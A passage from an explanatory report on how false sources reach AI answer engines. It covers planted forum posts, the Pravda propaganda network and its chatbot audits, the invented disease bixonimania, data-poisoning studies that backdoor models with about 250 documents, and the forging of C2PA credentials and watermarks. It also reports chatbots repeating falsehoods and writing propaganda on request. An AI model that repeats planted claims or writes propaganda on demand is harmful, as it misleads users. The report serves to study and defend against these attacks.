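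Checking new posts is not enough, because a poster can add a link later. In one case from the same subreddit, someone who appeared to be an ordinary member asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app. After other people had replied, the poster edited the message to add a link to the app. 404 Media reports that a moderator who suspected the app's makers were behind the post deleted the thread.

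Reddit looks for suspicious account behaviour as well as suspicious text. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit's automated systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in early 2026, and that users saw 20% less spam than a year before. Moderators still made more than half of all removals in late 2025. These figures don't show how much planted advice Reddit missed.

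Voting may offer some protection. *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an audit which found that Reddit's own AI search favoured formal comments with many upvotes. A new comment with no votes would be at a disadvantage there, and buying votes leaves a pattern that Reddit can detect. However, the preference for formal language would help text written by a language model.

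Deleting a post does not immediately remove it from AI answers. OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking AI citations, created four subreddits as an experiment and used bots to supply votes and replies. Reddit banned all four around 22 June 2026. According to *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026), AI systems kept citing the deleted pages, though less and less often, until about 8 August, almost seven weeks later. A marketer interviewed by The Star said ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day. If both accounts are typical, a post can influence answers before a moderator removes it and for weeks afterwards. The marketer plans to keep posting so that new material replaces whatever Reddit deletes.

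Answer engines can reduce the reward for such posts by using forums less. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations averaged 3.83% in the three weeks to 7 August and 0.52% in mid-August, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). The company that measured this warned that a fault in its data could explain the drop, but OtterlyAI found a similar fall in the US, from 4.01% to 0.44%. Tousseyn links the fall to a ChatGPT update, although the timing alone doesn't prove the cause. Citations of Reddit fell much less in Google's two AI search products, by 11% and 31%.

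ChatGPT still cites Reddit for some questions. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a question for which ChatGPT searched a single subreddit, accepted posts up to ten years old and took six of its eight citations from that subreddit. For questions like that, planting a comment in an old thread can still be worth a seller's effort. More generally, the marketing executive Steve Rubel told Axios that brands should be active on many channels, because the sources that AI systems favour keep changing.

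## False news sites and an invented disease

A seller who praises the Brackwell in an old forum thread uses the reputation of a real community. An author can also invent a source, by launching a news site or posting a research paper under a false name. A network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda has published falsehoods as news on a huge scale since 2022. In 2024 a researcher in Sweden posted two fake papers about an eye condition that does not exist, as an experiment.

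### The Pravda network

Pravda, Russian for "truth", is a group of about 150 sites that began publishing in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, counts around 40 Russian-language sites with addresses that name Ukrainian cities and regions, such as News-Kiev.ru. Others, such as NATO.News-Pravda.com, target readers abroad. The sites mostly copy and translate, and DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* describes more than 3.7 million articles that reuse material from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, put the output for 2024 at 3.6 million articles, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). That is about one article every nine seconds, so software must produce nearly all of them.

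SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic, put the network's English-language site at about a thousand visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, conclude that the network writes for AI systems and not for people. They also quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

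The talk shows that the idea had an audience in Moscow, but not what Pravda's operators intend. Another, more ordinary explanation for the low readership is that automated copying costs very little and a huge article count looks good in a report to whoever pays for it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

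Some of the text has reached sites that AI readers use heavily. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to 162 Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly four-fifths of the links were on Russian or Ukrainian pages. To an AI reader that follows one of these links, Wikipedia appears to endorse the Pravda article.

### Two audits that disagree

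NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the 207 false claims it had traced to the network. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. One question was why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not banned it, because Truth Social had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025).

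Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, a few weeks after NewsGuard published. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, in four separate sessions each in Manchester and Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 claims, each asked about in three ways | 13 prompts, each asked eight times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
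| Linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The chatbots linked to Pravda at fairly similar rates in the two audits, but NewsGuard found them repeating false claims at nearly seven times the rate the other audit did. The audits therefore disagree mostly about what chatbots did with the claims, and less about how often they came across the sites.

The prompts partly explain NewsGuard's total of 34%. A third of the answers were to someone who openly wanted propaganda. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request has failed, but no source has deceived it, and the total combines these failures with those in which a source did. Wording also made a large difference when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, asked four chatbots neutral, biased and malicious questions about the war. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that the chatbots cited Russian state-linked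 sources in just over 10% of answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of answers to malicious ones.

Scoring explains another part. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules, and that it mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Nobody outside NewsGuard can tell how many of the 151 answers this affects.

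The choice of chatbots matters because one can greatly change the average. In the second audit, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 14 of the 21 bad answers, and excluding it lowers the rate of bad answers from 5% to about 2%.

The first audit may also have made the second one easier for the chatbots. NewsGuard's report was widely covered, and five of Alyukov's 13 prompts came from it. When a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney tried two of NewsGuard's questions in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot called the claims false and linked to fact-checks (UTS, 2025). Publicity about an audit can partly correct the failure it reports by giving chatbots reliable sources to find.

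Both samples are effectively smaller than their answer counts. For three of the four chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested, repeated answers to the same prompt differed only 3–4% of the time. Asking each prompt eight times therefore added little information, and the 416 answers are closer to 13 observations of each chatbot. NewsGuard's 450 answers cover only 15 claims.

### Where reliable sources are missing

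Alyukov and colleagues found that 20 of the 34 answers with Pravda links came from prompts about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The other 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts. None came from the three prompts about broad claims that major media had already debunked. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda mainly in a *data void*, a topic on which a search finds little reliable material. They see this as evidence against "grooming", the theory that the network has successfully trained or steered the chatbots.

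Ridl argues that the two findings don't conflict, because propaganda works best where reliable information is scarce. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda translates everything its sources publish. But a network that publishes nearly ten thousand articles a day doesn't need to look for data voids. If it covers every subject, it will be the only source on some of them, and users will get the same answers whether or not its owners planned this.

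The distinction still matters for estimating the danger. If the data-void account is right, a chatbot gives a false answer only when someone asks a specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot fails to notice the problem, which will rarely happen to ordinary users. When it does, the warning may be weak. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the false claim, about a third presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

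Tests from 2026 mostly fit this account. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard to put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. When Russia shelled a famous thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that every chatbot caught that falsehood. The shelling was far from a data void, however, so this success is little evidence of how chatbots handle obscure claims. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported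 in July that chatbots were still citing a Russian outlet under EU sanctions.

### A disease that nobody has

An invented subject is a perfect data void. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how a claim gets from the web into a chatbot. She invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly turned the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she made its origin look credible with a fake university, a fake researcher and mentions in several places.

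Her team posted about it on the blogging site Medium in March 2024, then put two papers on the preprint server Preprints.org. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, by invented authors, went online on 26 April, 11 days after submission. According to its abstract, the condition affects 1 in 90,000 people and a program can detect it with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 6 May and describes a randomised trial in which blue light darkened the skin around the eyes.

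The papers contain jokes that any attentive reader should have noticed. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "the lying loser". The trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals" and was funded by the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The papers also credit a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise.

Readers need some knowledge to spot other clues. The suffix "-mania" is a psychiatric term. The trial divides patients by "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", but the real Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are mostly green, yellow and red. Three of its nine references are fake works with bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, the year before the team first published the word.

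Chatbots began to repeat the claim within weeks. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said blue light caused it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. Some of the prompts named bixonimania, and others described eyelid discolouration due to blue light.

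Osmanovic Thunström says that when she listed only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Her account is milder than some retellings, which suggest that anyone with itchy eyes would have received the diagnosis. The experiment shows that a chatbot can present a fake disease as real, but it does not include a count of how often each chatbot did so.

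### From a hoax to a citation

In November 2024 three dermatologists in India published a study of 250 real patients with dark circles under their eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM). *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, found that patients with worse dark circles spent more time on screens. One sentence discussing this finding described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second fake paper.

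That sentence gave the disease a peer-reviewed source. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more confident, though she reports no measurement. One later answer supports her. ACSH's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT called bixonimania probably made up, then days later described it as a "proposed new subtype of periorbital melanosis". The term "periorbital melanosis" does not appear in the second fake paper or in the abstract of the first, but the Indian study uses it throughout, so ChatGPT had probably drawn on the study or something derived from it. In the same month Copilot said the condition was not widely recognised, but still cited articles and case reports as evidence for it.

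*Cureus* retracted the study on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* reported the hoax on 7 April. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content", 23 months after posting it. Several chatbots then began describing the disease as fake. Publicity alone could explain the change, as with the BBC journalist's hot-dog championship.

### Which signs of credibility models notice

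In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models contested yes-or-no questions and real web pages arguing each side, then recorded which pages the answers agreed with. A page's relevance to the question mattered most, while features that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect. By this measure, the fake papers were well suited to convincing models, because nothing on the web was more relevant to a question about bixonimania.

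Later work found that models do respond to the apparent type of source. ACSH mentions research in which models accepted false medical claims more often from clinical-looking documents than from social media posts. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 open models conflicting statements attributed to different sources. The models preferred statements from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but repeating the statement from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

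In Chen and colleagues' tests of search agents, repetition did not help the attacker, but planted pages that cited one another worked better than pages that only seemed to agree independently. A careful reader would trust the seemingly independent pages more, because pages that cite one another may all depend on a single claim.

### Why ten copies are not ten witnesses

A short calculation shows how much this mistake can matter. Suppose an AI reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true before it searches, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose a typical site would report the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. One report is three times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by 3. The new odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

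If a second site checked the claim independently, its report multiplies the odds by 3 again. If it copied the first site, it would have published the same words whether the claim was true or false, so its report leaves the odds unchanged.

| Reports found | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 25% |

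An AI reader that treats ten copies of one report as ten independent reports becomes almost certain of a claim that is probably false. Occasional checking by the later sites helps little. If each of the nine later sites copies the first site 90% of the time and checks the claim itself the other 10%, ten reports raise the probability that the claim is true to only about 33%.

Even 25% is too generous for a site that republishes whatever its sources run. Such a site is as likely to repeat their false claims as their true ones, so the AI reader learns nothing from it beyond what the original outlet said. Lawfare describes how this copying spreads a narrative across fringe sites until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it.

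A lack of news coverage can also be evidence against a claim. Suppose a major news agency would report the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. If the agency has published nothing, that multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95, and the probability drops from 25% to about 7%. This reasoning should have exposed the Truth Social story as false, because news outlets would have widely reported a ban on Trump's network. It works less well for small events that the agency would ignore either way, which is why data voids are hard to handle.

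### Reading a page and learning from it

A false source can reach an answer through retrieval or training. In *retrieval*, the system fetches the page when the user asks a question. The falsehood can appear in answers within days, often with a link to the page, and stops appearing when the page disappears from the search results. In *training*, the developer includes the page in the text the model learns from. The falsehood then takes months to appear, comes without a link, and can persist after the page is gone, until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

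Osmanovic Thunström designed her experiment around training data, particularly Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers use. But the first answers almost certainly came from live search, because they appeared within weeks of the first blog post, too soon for a developer to collect the text, train a model and release it. By 2026, answers could have come from either training data or live search.

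The Pravda audits also can't show whether false answers come from training or retrieval. A link to a Pravda page suggests retrieval, but a false answer without a link could come from either. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide when to search the web, as it would for an ordinary user. To isolate the effect of training, an auditor would have to turn off search and compare models whose training data ended before and after Pravda published a claim.

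Experiments suggest that manipulating a model through its training data takes very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models on text that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

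The trigger phrase had no other meaning in the training data, so nothing contradicted the planted documents. A false claim about Zelenskyy competes with an enormous amount of other text about him, so it is misleading to compare the planted documents with Pravda's articles, even though Pravda publishes 250 of them in under 40 minutes. Bixonimania is closer to the trigger phrase because the word had appeared nowhere else. A few hundred pages might well be enough to make a model present the disease as real, though nobody has reported testing this.

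False claims about familiar subjects can also affect a model. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to make harmful medical statements but still scored normally on standard tests. Developers usually remove near-identical documents before training, which would shrink Pravda's archive considerably, though translations and paraphrases can survive.

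### Rating sources, tracing claims and declining to answer

The simplest defence is a list of unreliable sites, which a developer can exclude from both search results and training data. It suits Pravda, whose addresses researchers have already catalogued. With such a list, chatbots could also have included the warning missing from all but one of those 30 answers. NewsGuard sells such ratings to AI companies, so it gains when the problem looks serious, though that doesn't make the ratings wrong. The list will always lag behind new sites, because a new web address costs only a few dollars. Ratings also fail when a falsehood appears on a respectable site. The bixonimania papers were posted on a genuine preprint server and cited in a peer-reviewed journal.

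An AI reader can instead trace a claim to its first appearance and count origins rather than pages. It would group near-identical texts, including translations, follow their links and references, and see which came first. Every claim about bixonimania traces back to the same invented authors, whose university appears nowhere else. A program could also have looked up the nine references and found that some did not exist. A Pravda article usually traces back to a Russian outlet or a Telegram channel, which the AI reader could then judge directly.

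Tracing a claim to its source can fail. Authors can backdate pages, rewrite a claim so that it no longer resembles the original, or omit the source. The Medium post that started bixonimania is now a dead link. Cryptographic signatures can show who published a text, but a false report can still carry a valid signature. Tracing also requires extra searches for each claim, so developers will probably reserve it for subjects such as medicine and elections. Even when tracing shows that ten reports came from one, the AI reader still has to decide whether to believe that report.

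An AI reader should sometimes decline to answer. If a correct answer gains the user 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, it makes sense to answer only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. In the example above, a reader that treated the ten copies as one source would be only 25% confident and should decline, but it would answer confidently if it mistook them for ten independent sources.

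NewsGuard found that by August 2025 the leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to more than a third of its news prompts, nearly twice the rate of a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Part of the increase therefore comes from chatbots answering questions they used to avoid. They also gave more correct answers than the year before.

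A flat refusal, however, doesn't help the user much. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines show a warning when a query falls into a data void and pass the same warning to the chatbots that use them. They also want search companies to work with news organisations to fill the gaps in advance, though this is possible only for gaps that someone has noticed.

With such a warning, a chatbot could describe the evidence and let the user judge it. If a user asked whether an independent institute had tested the Brackwell 20, the chatbot could reply that only the seller's page and the institute's own website mention the test, and that it found no other record of the institute. This reply would be accurate even if the institute were real but new.

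## Forged Content Credentials and copied watermarks

An AI reader that traces a claim to its origin often relies on clues an author can fake, such as the date on a page, but a cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed records of origin, called *Content Credentials*, to photographs, videos and documents. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use the standard, and AI companies now use it to mark files their models produce.

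### What a valid signature proves

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The process works like this:

1. The camera records statements about the picture, such as the time and the camera model. C2PA calls these *assertions*.
2. The camera computes a *hash* of the image, a short number that a standard formula derives from the file's data. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another image with the same one.
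3. The camera lists the assertions and the hash in a *claim*, and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
4. The camera adds a *certificate*, in which an outside authority or the manufacturer states whose key it is. The whole package is a *manifest*, which normally travels in the file's metadata.
5. A checker recomputes the hash, tests the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a *trust list* of issuers it accepts. It should also ask whether the issuer has since revoked the certificate.

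If the newspaper crops the picture, the old hash no longer matches, so the editing program creates a new manifest that records the crop. C2PA recommends creating one at significant moments, such as when someone exports the edited file.

| What the checker finds | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| No manifest | Nothing about the file's origin |
| The hash does not match | Someone changed the file after signing, or attached a manifest from another file |
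| Valid signature, unknown issuer | The file is unchanged since signing, but nobody the checker trusts vouches for the signer |
| Valid signature, revoked certificate | The issuer no longer vouches for the key |
| Valid signature, trusted issuer, certificate in force | Someone with the named signer's key signed these claims about this exact file |

Even the last result doesn't show that the claims are true. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the identity of the signer, so a checker still has to decide whether to believe that signer. Someone might have stolen the signing key. A photographer could point the camera at a printed fake, and the camera would accurately record that it took a picture. The Brackwell's seller could register a company in the name of his invented institute and sign its test report.

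The signer is usually a device or a program. A named person can also endorse a picture, but CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, a companion specification, treats this as a separate signal with its own signature.

heise online's *Photo news* compares C2PA's certificates with those behind the padlock in a web browser. The padlock shows that the browser has a secure connection to the named site, and a site full of invented news can have one. Content Credentials give an AI reader the same kind of information about a file.

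### How a Nikon camera signed a picture it had not taken

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

The flaw was in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture and lets the photographer choose a stored raw file (unprocessed image data) as the first shot. zsystemuser's *Content Inauthentication* explains that the camera did not check whether this file was authentic. It signed the combined picture even if the new exposure added nothing visible.

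Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and had turned on signing in only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He then moved the memory card to the signing camera and used the stored photo as the first exposure, and the resulting image had valid credentials.

That was still a photograph of a screen, but within weeks Horshack had the camera sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug dressed as a pilot in a cockpit. A checker would have found a matching hash, a valid signature and a genuine Nikon certificate. The cryptography worked, but the camera's software had signed an image the camera hadn't taken.

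Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. The suspension stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Later that month, Nikon told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost their proof, because Nikon said the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid.

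Revoking a certificate works only if verification tools check whether it has been revoked. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced them to check, his fakes failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to make this the default. An AI reader that relied on such a tool's default settings would have kept accepting the pug as an authentic photograph after Nikon revoked the certificate.

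The service had still not returned a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Other manufacturers have continued. In May 2026, Canon began offering news organisations a system that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and verifies a picture's history, at first for two camera models (Canon, 2026).

Horshack's method was too laborious for most people, and there is no sign that anyone used it to spread a fake. But a forger who wants to deceive many AI readers needs only one camera with such a flaw, and can search more devices and programs for one as trust lists grow.

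### Watermarks inside text

A *watermark* is a pattern in the content itself that a detector can find but a person normally can't. AI companies add watermarks because metadata is easy to lose. For example, a paragraph copied out of a document loses the document's credentials but keeps the watermark in its words.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. A model often has to choose between words that would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". This choice is normally based on a random number, but the watermark bases it on a secret key and the few preceding words. Someone with the key can later check whether the word choices fit it.

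Watermark detection is less reliable in short passages. As a simplified example, suppose a passage contains 100 choices, each between two equally likely words, and the key selects one word in each pair. Text written without the key would match its selections about 50 times, and watermarked text would match all 100. If someone edited the watermarked text so that half the choices became random, it would still match about 75 times, which unmarked text would do by luck only about once in 3.5 million passages. With only 20 choices, the same editing would leave about 15 matches, which unmarked text reaches about 2% of the time. A detector that accepted such short passages would wrongly flag many written by humans.

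Factual text and computer code also carry weaker marks, because they leave the model fewer free choices. A complete rewrite removes the mark altogether.

Anthropic says a detected mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. The mark can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases could pick up an AI signature when the press officers who wrote them use Claude to tidy them up. Anthropic replies that light proofreading changes so few words that the mark may not register. A translation, however, carries the full mark, because Claude chooses every word. An eyewitness report that a journalist writes in Ukrainian and has Claude translate will therefore look like AI output, and a text with no mark may still be a lie that someone typed by hand.

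### Removing a watermark and copying one

An attacker may want to remove a watermark to hide that AI made a picture, or to forge one so that a picture seems to come from a model that did not make it.

*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that adding a second watermark to an image can erase the first, and that this takes no special skill. The last person to mark the image can then plausibly claim to have created it. Some companies' watermarks make small changes to a finished image's pixels. These changes have to be faint to stay invisible, so regenerating the image with another model easily removes them.

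A single watermarked picture can be enough to forge a watermark, without the company's key or a large collection of marked pictures. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on artificial patterns, with no real watermarks, to judge whether an image looks watermarked. They used it to copy the mark from one picture to another without knowing how the watermarking system worked, and did this for several systems that add a mark after an image is finished.

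Other systems build the mark into the random noise an image generator starts from, which makes it harder to remove. *Reject and Report* (2026) describes forging these marks too, again from one marked picture, using a different model in place of the company's own. One example shows a forged mark on a real photograph from a US military picture library. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports copying marks onto real photographs, using ready-made image generators.

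Watermark copying attacks succeed because the watermark isn't tied to what the picture shows. Anyone can copy a C2PA manifest from one photograph to another, but the manifest's hash will not match the new photograph and the checker will reject it. A watermark can't rely on an exact hash because it has to survive cropping, compression and screenshots. A detector that tolerates these changes may also accept a watermark copied onto a picture that the company's model never produced.

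### Discrediting a genuine photograph

Suppose the flooded-street picture embarrasses the mayor, and the mayor's supporters copy an AI generator's watermark onto it, post the altered version and invite people to test it. The generator's detector finds the watermark, so fact-checkers may call the photograph fake, and a filtering agent that discards AI images will remove it. People sometimes call this benefit to the mayor a *liar's dividend*, meaning that once convincing fakes are common, a person can dismiss true evidence as fake.

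The supporters may not need to copy the mark. They could ask an AI tool to alter an unimportant corner of the picture, and the tool might then mark the whole file as AI-manipulated. The mark would be genuine and technically accurate. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that people often use Claude to convert or edit material from elsewhere, so a mark doesn't establish who made the original.

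The photographer's best evidence is the original file, with the camera's signature and a trusted timestamp. Neither attack changes that file. But an AI reader that receives only the marked copy won't see the original, so it has to search for earlier versions before it rejects the picture.

*Reject and Report* proposes a "forgery-evident" watermark, meant to let a detector recognise a forged mark instead of accepting it as the generator's own. The paper tests the watermark against copying onto real photographs and against new images that inherit an old mark.

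Someone can fool an AI reader by removing a mark if the reader treats a missing mark as proof that a person made something, or by copying a mark onto a picture if the reader treats a detected mark as proof that the picture is fake. The reader can avoid both mistakes by recording the mark's presence or absence as one piece of evidence about how someone produced the file, and judging separately whether the picture shows what its caption claims.

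### Most honest content has no credentials

A simpler policy would be to trust only content with valid credentials. This would exclude most forged content, but also much honest content. Older cameras don't sign pictures, and Anthropic notes that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can strip its metadata. A platform that converts or resaves uploads may therefore remove credentials without anyone meaning to hide anything.

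How much a credential should count depends on how common credentials are. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI reader collects 1,000 news pictures, 900 genuine and 100 fake. Suppose also that 5% of the genuine pictures have valid credentials, and that forgers get them for 1% of the fakes.

| | Genuine | Fake | Share that is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid credentials | 45 | 1 | 98% |
| No valid credentials | 855 | 99 | 90% |

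Before the check, a picture had a 90% chance of being genuine. Valid credentials raise this to 98%, but a lack of them lowers it only to 89.6%. Out of 1,000 such pictures, a filter that required valid credentials would block 99 fakes and 855 genuine pictures.

If 80% of genuine pictures had credentials and the rate for fakes stayed the same, 180 genuine pictures and 99 fakes would have none. An unsigned picture would then have about a 65% chance of being genuine, so missing credentials would be a good reason to look further. Similarly, if a news agency signs every picture, an unsigned picture with its name on it deserves suspicion, though the credentials may be missing only because someone took a screenshot.

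Wider use could also make valid credentials less informative. If forgers got credentials for 5% of their fakes, the same rate as honest photographers get for their pictures, a signed picture would have a 90% chance of being genuine, no higher than before the AI reader checked its credentials.

Text is a harder case because plain text can't carry metadata. A paragraph copied from a signed PDF into a forum post loses the PDF's credentials. Much of what AI readers use is web text, such as comments, reviews and product descriptions, so requiring credentials would leave them with little to read.

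### What EU law now requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the images, audio, video and text that their AI systems generate, in a form that software can detect. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December to comply, under an amending law passed in July (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Faegre Drinker, a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

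A voluntary code published in June explains how to comply. By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed it, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duty but must show that it complies another way.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) normally requires both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, on the grounds that no single technique is good enough for most content. Plain text needs only a watermark. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, says C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. Companies must also test their marks against deliberate removal and copying, but the code doesn't specify what counts as passing.

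The code exempts very short text and expects watermarks only above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The comments planted in the Cornell study of research agents were shorter than that, so a model could write one without having to mark it. The law also doesn't cover false claims that people write themselves.

An AI reader may have trouble checking existing marks. Companies must offer free detection, but they may limit plain-text detectors to verified experts because the results are less reliable. Anyone can use Anthropic's file checker, but its text detector is available only to approved organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers. A rival's answer engine would probably not qualify. Each company also has its own detector, so a service checking a picture for watermarks may have to query them one by one. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

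### Using credentials to weigh sources

The code contains little about systems that read marked content. It encourages but does not require search engines to preserve the metadata on AI-generated files, and it leaves developers to decide whether an answer engine or agent uses credentials at all when weighing sources.

A developer who wants to use Content Credentials has to build a separate check, because a system that reads only the extracted text of a page never receives the image files that contain them. Ordinary software can verify the signature, so a language model doesn't have to judge whether it is valid. But the assertions inside a manifest are still untrusted content, because a signer can include an instruction to AI systems in one of them and the signature will still be valid. It would be safer to give the model only the result of the check and the signer's verified name.

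That name is most useful when the AI reader already has a reason to trust it. If established testing laboratories signed their reports, an assistant shopping for a dehumidifier could look for the signature of a laboratory it already knew. The Brackwell's seller could sign his invented report with his own key or that of a company he had just registered, but not with the laboratory's.

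## Email spam filters, and whether filtering ends the contest

Email providers have used software to decide which messages people see for more than two decades, and spammers have rewritten their messages to get past it for just as long. Most of these filters did not use language models, but they did the same job as today's filtering agents, against writers who adapted in the same way. Their history is therefore evidence of how such a contest develops over many years.

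### Filters that count words

In the early 2000s the most popular kind of spam filter was *naive Bayes*, which learns from messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. It gives each word a weight and adds the weights up:

log(odds of spam) = log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

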